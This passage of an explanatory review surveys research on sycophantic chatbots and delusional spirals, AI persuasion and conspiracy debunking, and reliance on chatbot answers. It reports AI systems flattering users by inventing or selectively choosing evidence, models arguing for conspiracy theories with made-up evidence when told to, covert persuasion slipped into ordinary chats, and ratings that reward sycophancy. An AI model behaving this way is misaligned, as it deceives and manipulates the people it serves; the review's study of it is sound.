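Drop-out also makes the exact figures less trustworthy. In the random group, 16.1% of players left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. If baffled players were the ones who left, the results overstate the random group's success. But drop-out cannot explain the gap, because the random group's success rate would still be roughly a quarter if everyone who left were counted as a failure. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by including partial answers from people who quit, which they had intended to exclude.

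Random examples did not solve the problem either. Only three in ten players in that group found the rule, and the group's confidence fell by 57 points, so most players ended up doubtful and still wrong. That is better than being confident and wrong, but a person might well prefer a chatbot that makes them feel they are making progress.

### The conversation as a loop

Two triples are a very short conversation. Chandra and colleagues's *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates 100 rounds, in which the user's opinion can change after every reply. The subject is a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each round has four steps:

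1. The user states an opinion, and does so in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately collects some facts that bear on the question (two in the simulations).
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
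4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The simulated chatbot is not given the true answer and is not programmed to persuade anyone.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise in the user's confidence in the false answer over the course of the conversation. They call the spiral catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99% within the 100 rounds. This definition is looser than the medical definition of a delusion, because the simulated user would change their mind at once given enough contrary evidence.

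Suppose a woman thinks a vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and it is in fact safe. Each fact about it has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If the vaccine were dangerous, these chances would be reversed. She happens to say that she has doubts, and the chatbot replies with a report of a severe reaction. Because she believes the chatbot is impartial, she judges such a report to be 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), and her belief in the danger rises from 50% to 60%. A second report raises it to 69%, a fifth to 88% and a twelfth to just over 99%. Each reassuring report would cancel an alarming one, so her belief depends on how many more alarming reports than reassuring ones she sees.

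The first step makes the later ones more likely. When she is 60% sure of the falsehood, she has a 60% chance of voicing her doubts again, and a chatbot that always flatters will support them again. At 88%, she has an 88% chance of voicing them. Had she begun by saying that the vaccine was probably safe, the same process might have led her to the truth for equally bad reasons. When simulated users started out evenly split between the two views and the sycophancy rate was 100%, the direction was random, and half of them became 99% sure of the falsehood.

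Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. At a rate of zero, under 1% of conversations left the user certain of something false, and only because of a run of misleading facts. A rate of 10% raised that figure significantly. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Tailoring responses to the user's opinion therefore does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

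### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a sycophantic chatbot from inventing things reduced the number of spirals, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate. The chatbot reported only true facts, but it still picked the most agreeable one.

In the example, both facts in a round point to the truth 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has at least one true fact that supports the false view, and it reports that fact if the woman voices that view. She thinks the chatbot picks its facts at random, and she would expect 60% of them to suggest danger if the vaccine really were dangerous. She therefore mistakes the chatbot's selection of true facts about a safe vaccine for a random sample of facts about a dangerous one.

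This works only while she keeps voicing her doubts. When she says the vaccine seems safe, the chatbot supports that too, and it has a suitable fact in 84% of rounds. If the chatbot always flatters, the pulls toward and away from the truth balance when she is about 71% sure the vaccine is dangerous. The facts tend to move her back toward the truth if she is less sure than that, and further from it if she is more sure. With these numbers, no more than about 15% of conversations can end in false certainty, compared with half when the chatbot is allowed to invent evidence.

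The other remedy is to warn users. The "informed" user described by Chandra and colleagues knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters. She starts out treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the answer to her question together as the conversation proceeds. On average this works well. If the chatbot flatters often, she notices that its replies track her own opinions and discounts them, so her confidence stays near 50%.

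A few informed users still spiralled. When the chatbot could invent facts, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial one at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%. From 60% up, spirals became rarer because the flattery was too obvious. When the researchers combined the two remedies, pairing informed users with a flattering chatbot that stated only true facts, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot at every rate from 20% up. The truthful flatterer was more dangerous to informed users than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

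But probability theory limits how often an informed user can go wrong. If she understands her source correctly, she should be mistaken about one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. So, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible, she cannot reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in much more than 1% of conversations. The alarming rates are all for the user who wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Her arithmetic may be ideal, but she trusts a source that does not deserve it, and the paper's title somewhat obscures how much the results depend on this misplaced trust.

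Conlon and Schwardmann's formal model, in which users discount the flattery they expect, has a more optimistic result than Chandra and colleagues' model. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the average user after a single message, while Chandra and colleagues count the few users who go badly wrong over a hundred rounds. The two results need not conflict, because the average can improve while those few get worse.

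### How realistic are the assumptions?

The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, but real users can look things up and sometimes find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this helps. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. When they saw the correct answer after each discussion, a chatbot that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. When they didn't see the correct answers, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

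People did learn to discount a bad source, but only when they could check its advice against the correct answers. Without those answers, they did much worse than the informed user in the simulations, who works out the chatbot's habits from its replies alone. The comparison is limited, partly because Jones and colleagues chose questions so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from, which left people little to check the advice against. Their chatbot also argued for an assigned answer, whether or not the participant agreed with it. Even so, no one can supply the correct answer to many of the questions on which flattery is most tempting, such as whether a marriage is worth saving.

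A later model by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, adds outside evidence to the loop. The strength of the loop is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. When this product is small, the user drifts back towards an open mind, but above a threshold, a conviction sustains itself. Strong and genuine evidence can still overturn it, though a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts remains the harder case, as it was for Chandra and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues also propose a check in which the user opens several fresh conversations on the same question, leans slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and sees whether the chatbot's evidence changes to match.

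The simulations also leave out friends. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, placed chatbot users in a simulated social network and found that a few well-connected people who learn the truth can pull the whole group out of a false belief. But this result is partly built into the model, because these people move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else's opinion. Friends may also share the false belief. And leaving friends out may be closest to reality for the users of most concern, since Chandra and colleagues note that people in reported cases of AI-associated psychosis often withdraw from those around them.

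A more serious limitation is that the woman in the example began at 50%, while few people think it an even bet that they have overturned modern physics. If she began at one in a million, she would need 46 net items of support to become 99% sure, and she would bring the idea up in only one round in a million. The model therefore explains how someone becomes convinced of one side of an open question much better than how they come to believe something outlandish. Real users might reach an outlandish belief by small steps, each plausible once they have accepted the last, or the chatbot might raise the idea first. Neither theory covers these routes. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, did find signs that users and chatbots influenced each other in the chat logs of 19 people, but this statistical pattern does not establish cause.

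The simulated user also treats every reply as new evidence. In a real conversation, the tenth supportive message may just restate the first, and a careful reasoner would give it almost no weight. Someone who mistakes repetition for corroboration would spiral faster than in the model, with no evidence beyond the first message.

The two theories show that a person can arrive at a confident false belief without laziness or wishful thinking if they misjudge how the chatbot selects what it tells them. The simulations cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because Chandra and colleagues say they set their values arbitrarily, though with an eye to plausibility, and the rate of spirals depends heavily on those values. For the sycophancy rate, they cite a range of 50% to 70% from tests of leading models, while Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which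 people asked Claude for guidance. Neither figure measures π, the share of replies in which the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user. Multiplying a simulated percentage by the number of users therefore would not give a sound estimate of how many people are affected.

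## Can talking to a chatbot change a belief, and does the change last?

A chatbot can also argue against a user's belief or for a new one. In the main experiments, a single conversation of around ten minutes moved people's beliefs by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. How long the change lasts seems to depend on the belief. In one study, belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months later, but in another, more than half of the effect on political opinions was gone after a month. The effect almost disappears when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it can raise its subject only when an opportunity comes up.

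### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs seemed to meet needs other than accuracy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence had not been compelling enough, or specific enough to each believer's reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed the answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic.

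Someone who thinks the US government brought down the Twin Towers may argue that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. A chatbot can immediately reply that steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point, so the towers could fall without the steel melting. Few people could give such a quick and specific answer to whatever conspiracy theory came up.

Among the study's 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by 20% on average, an effect that "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to Nieman Lab. Costello and colleagues also found that people became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories the chatbot had not mentioned.

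In 2026 the journal Science attached a warning to the paper. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, by Phelan, reports that the published dataset contained stray rows from a coding error and that the paper and the analysis code applied the screening criteria differently. The researchers report that a corrected analysis gives results of much the same size, and the journal set out to check this. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The evidence for the immediate effect therefore doesn't depend on the flawed dataset, though the two-month result has less independent support.

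### Why the arguments work

The original chatbot was well informed, polite, fluent and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have persuaded people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these qualities one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. With the original set-up, belief fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 in a control group. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

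Warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the replies. But when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Although the first experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences between the other versions, the facts fairly clearly caused most of the drop in belief. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than those who trusted it.

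A single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. Appeals to the person's values may not add much. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues on Democracy*) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They found no significant difference between a chatbot that tailored its information to the claim and one that tailored its arguments to the person's values.

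### Talking people into them

If chatbots persuade people by giving them information, false information might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

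A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effect, because it argued for the theory in 97% of conversations when told to. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

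That reversal was typical. In the experiment without safeguards, corrections left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But the correction came immediately after the deception, from a chatbot that had access to the exact claims it needed to rebut. People misled at home would seldom get such a correction. Arguments against a conspiracy theory also produced large shifts more often, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour, although the average shifts were similar.

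People also liked the misleading chatbot better. Those who talked to it rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterward than those who talked to the debunking version. The two groups rated their chatbots as about equally unbiased.

### What makes a chatbot politically persuasive

The largest experiments concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly assigned British adults to chatbots instructed to persuade them of a set position. The study involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to a control group.

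The most useful difference between the chatbots was how much information they gave people. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27% gain, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Special training also made the chatbots more persuasive, by as much as 51%. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Model size mattered less. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about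 1.6 points.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers personalised the chatbots by giving them the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Any chatbot can adapt to what a person writes during a conversation, so the experiment shows only that knowing about the person beforehand adds little.

Experiments on voting found similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate or a ballot proposal in three to five exchanges. The experiments covered presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a federal election in Canada, and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than political advertising typically does.

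*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 6,923 participants in which chatbots were more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half to do so, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the chatbot did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Typed conversation with strangers favours fast writers, so the result may not extend to talking with a friend in person.

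### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments on British politics, automated checks rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them wrong.

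The falsehoods do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The falsehoods probably appear because a chatbot pushed to keep producing claims runs out of well-supported ones.

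True claims have little advantage either, because people can't check dozens of claims while they chat. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A chatbot can therefore use the method that answers the point about jet fuel to give equally specific and prompt reasons to believe in secret spraying.

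This puts most of the responsibility on whoever builds or instructs the chatbot. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations it didn't argue for the conspiracy at all, often because it started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

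A smaller effect remained because a chatbot can mislead with true statements. It might correctly report that governments have seeded clouds and tested substances on people without their consent, and leave the user to draw a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately would not catch this. The truthful but selective chatbot in the simulations of delusional spirals posed much the same problem.

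Developers differ in what they allow their models to do. In a later experiment, the researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

### How much remains after weeks or months

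| Study | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on British policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Voters' preferences | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on British policy | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

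In the last of these studies, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A shift that is still measurable after so long is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the remaining shift is small, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew it or add to it.

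Changes to conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes to opinions on tax or immigration because conspiracy beliefs depend on claims about what happened. Someone who learns that a favourite piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to rely on it again. Opinions on tax or immigration also depend on values, and people keep hearing arguments from the other side. No study has directly compared the two over the same period, so this is only a guess.

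One small study found effects on moral judgements that had not faded after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the wrongness of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Drift could explain some of the drop, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the comparison scenarios started near the middle, where they had less room to drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out, but the result needs testing in a larger trial.

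### Do people act on it?

Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

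The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign (16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the techniques). The experiment compared only eight strategies, all of which worked fairly well, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between attitudes and action. Still, the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not support the cause, and behaviour mostly among those who did.

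Effects on behaviour may not last, either. The team that tested debaters also compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers. People who talked to the chatbot gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while the fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe in private. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had changed private beliefs substantially. The posts were mock ones because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

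### When people choose their own subjects

All of these experiments paid people to discuss a set subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, some people spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only in passing when a related subject came up. Others used the normal assistant for those eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

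Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion, which could easily be due to chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The assistant had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a subject with obvious links to jobs and money. They then added economic news and suggested questions to the home page, which raised the figure to 60%. Lack of opportunity explains only part of the small effect, though. If the entire effect came from that 60%, it would still average only about 0.06 SD per person, so a few passing remarks seem to be much weaker than a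 sustained argument. The tenfold gap is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of some hidden remarks had weeks to fade.

The experiment is reassuring about companies that try to slip their opinions into conversations about other things. A chatbot that does this more often risks discovery, as happened in May 2025 when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. The result is less reassuring about subjects that people raise themselves. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a slanted chatbot about vaccines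 or a political candidate is in much the same position, except that they chose the subject and may care more about the answer.

Debunking has the opposite problem, because people who are sure that the government brought down the Twin Towers have little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue with them. They are more likely to put their theory to a general assistant, which has no instructions to change their minds and tends to favour the user's side, according to the experiments on sycophancy. We don't yet know whether it would correct them as well as the chatbots in the debunking experiments did.

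## Do people think less for themselves when a chatbot is at hand?

Chatbots in the persuasion experiments gave people reasons to change their minds, but in ordinary use people often take the answer without considering the reasons. Experiments show that they accept many wrong answers this way, and that they do somewhat worse on their own after about ten minutes of help. Nobody yet knows whether months of such help leave people less able to think, although data from a mathematics tutoring program suggest that students are learning less. Some people also let a chatbot make personal decisions for them, though rarely to an extreme degree.

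### When is it reasonable to take a source's word?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic account of epistemic dependence, or reliance on others for one's beliefs. He said he believed in relativity although he couldn't follow the mathematics, and argued that this was rational because he had good reasons to think that physicists had good reasons for it. He thought someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

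This kind of trust depends on knowing something about the expert, above all that they have done the necessary work. A layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks and otherwise has to check one expert by asking others. Hardwig wrote that rational deference becomes impossible when people can't find out who the experts are.

This account doesn't fit chatbots well. A chatbot answers questions about tax, chest pain and marriage in the same fluent style, so users can learn little from the style about how reliable each answer is. Relying on it is reasonable when users have grounds for trust, such as a good record on similar questions or references they can look up. The obvious danger is that users trust a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants, but they could also lose the skills needed to notice a mistake, even if the chatbot were nearly always right.

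Researchers have measured whether people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, whether they perform worse once it is taken away, and whether they let it make personal decisions for them. A person could easily do one of these without the others.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in all. They used seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, which psychologists use to see whether people check a tempting answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

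In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when it was wrong.

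People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points.

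Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, and some people may have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Trusting the chatbot wasn't obviously foolish either, since people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, averaged over its right and wrong answers, slightly more than those working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be rational. It is more worrying that confidence rose by 12 points, from 65% to 77%, while accuracy rose by only about five. This effect differs from the confidence people gain when a chatbot agrees with them, because here it only supplied answers.

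Another experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group.

Paying and correcting people also improved their accuracy when they had no chatbot. On the one puzzle each participant attempted unaided, these incentives raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, they raised it from 31% to 46%. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and 19 with them. One unaided puzzle per person is a rough baseline, but there is no sign that incentives made this drop smaller.

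### Doing worse once the chatbot is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The chatbot had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers recruited 1,222 people across three experiments and analysed data from 1,058 of them.

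| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: chatbot group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. In all, exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and 3% of the chatbot group, which left more weak students in the chatbot group. The second experiment tested everyone before the chatbot was available. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically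 significant. The reading experiment, which was much smaller, did find more skipping in the chatbot group.

Less practice could produce a gap like this even if the chatbot damaged no one's ability. By the final problems, the comparison group in the second experiment had worked through 11 fraction problems themselves, while many people in the chatbot group had copied the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel slower and more of an effort, which would explain the skipping. People might also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot and had no money at stake.

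Missing practice matters more when people are learning something they will need later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that none had used before. All could search the web, and half could also use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower than the other group (d = 0.74), which is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%.

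The chatbot group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without a chatbot ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical chatbot user, so those without a chatbot probably learned from fixing their own mistakes. Programmers who cannot find errors would also struggle to check AI-written code.

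In two pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. The main study used screen recordings to make sure that the comparison group complied.

### What the brain-scan study found

The best-known study in this area is much weaker than these experiments. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to study 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without either tool used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the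 differences, and the researchers concluded that using the chatbot builds up "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they guarded against chance findings. They also described one result from the fourth session as going in opposite directions in different parts of the paper.

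Even if the EEG differences are real, weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or attention rather than less thinking. The search-engine users also had outside help, yet they quoted their essays about as well as people who had none, so the ChatGPT users' poor quoting may only show that people don't remember sentences they did not write.

### Handing over personal decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Researchers can't mark a decision to leave a partner right or wrong as they can a fraction problem, so the team looked for conversations that might lead people away from the facts or from their own values. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which was again studying its own product.

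A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to it, and that the user would hand over actions that depend on personal values. For the third risk, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, regularly delegating important decisions as moderate, and delegating many decisions across different parts of life as severe.

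| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk from handing over moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe risk from handing over actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |

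Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but ratings could meet that standard and still often confuse mild risk with moderate.

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots are widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The number of people affected can't be inferred from this, since one heavy user may account for many conversations.

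Users mostly asked for this kind of guidance and seldom pushed back. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude often gave a firm verdict on someone it knew only from the user's account. In some conversations about dating, it wrote the full text of dozens of messages and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages regretted it at once, and one said "it wasn't me".

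In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. The pattern makes sense, because people who have accepted a falsehood don't know they have anything to complain about. Training on such ratings may therefore reward the behaviour, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks probably did in April 2025. The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

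Transcripts don't show what happens after a conversation ends. If someone sends a message that Claude wrote and loses a friend over it, the researchers would know only if the person came back to the same conversation and said so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their count of actual harm is probably a minimum. But transcripts also don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and they might have sent something worse. Some people also knowingly hand over a decision and are content with the result, which Sharma and colleagues do not count as harm.

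### When relying on a chatbot helps

People are not always worse off for losing a skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Handing over part of a task can also help when time is short. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and got 33% right when they worked alone. Those who regularly used the chatbot got 71% right when it answered correctly, but only 12% when it answered incorrectly. People may put the effort they save into something more useful, although none of these experiments measured what they did with it.

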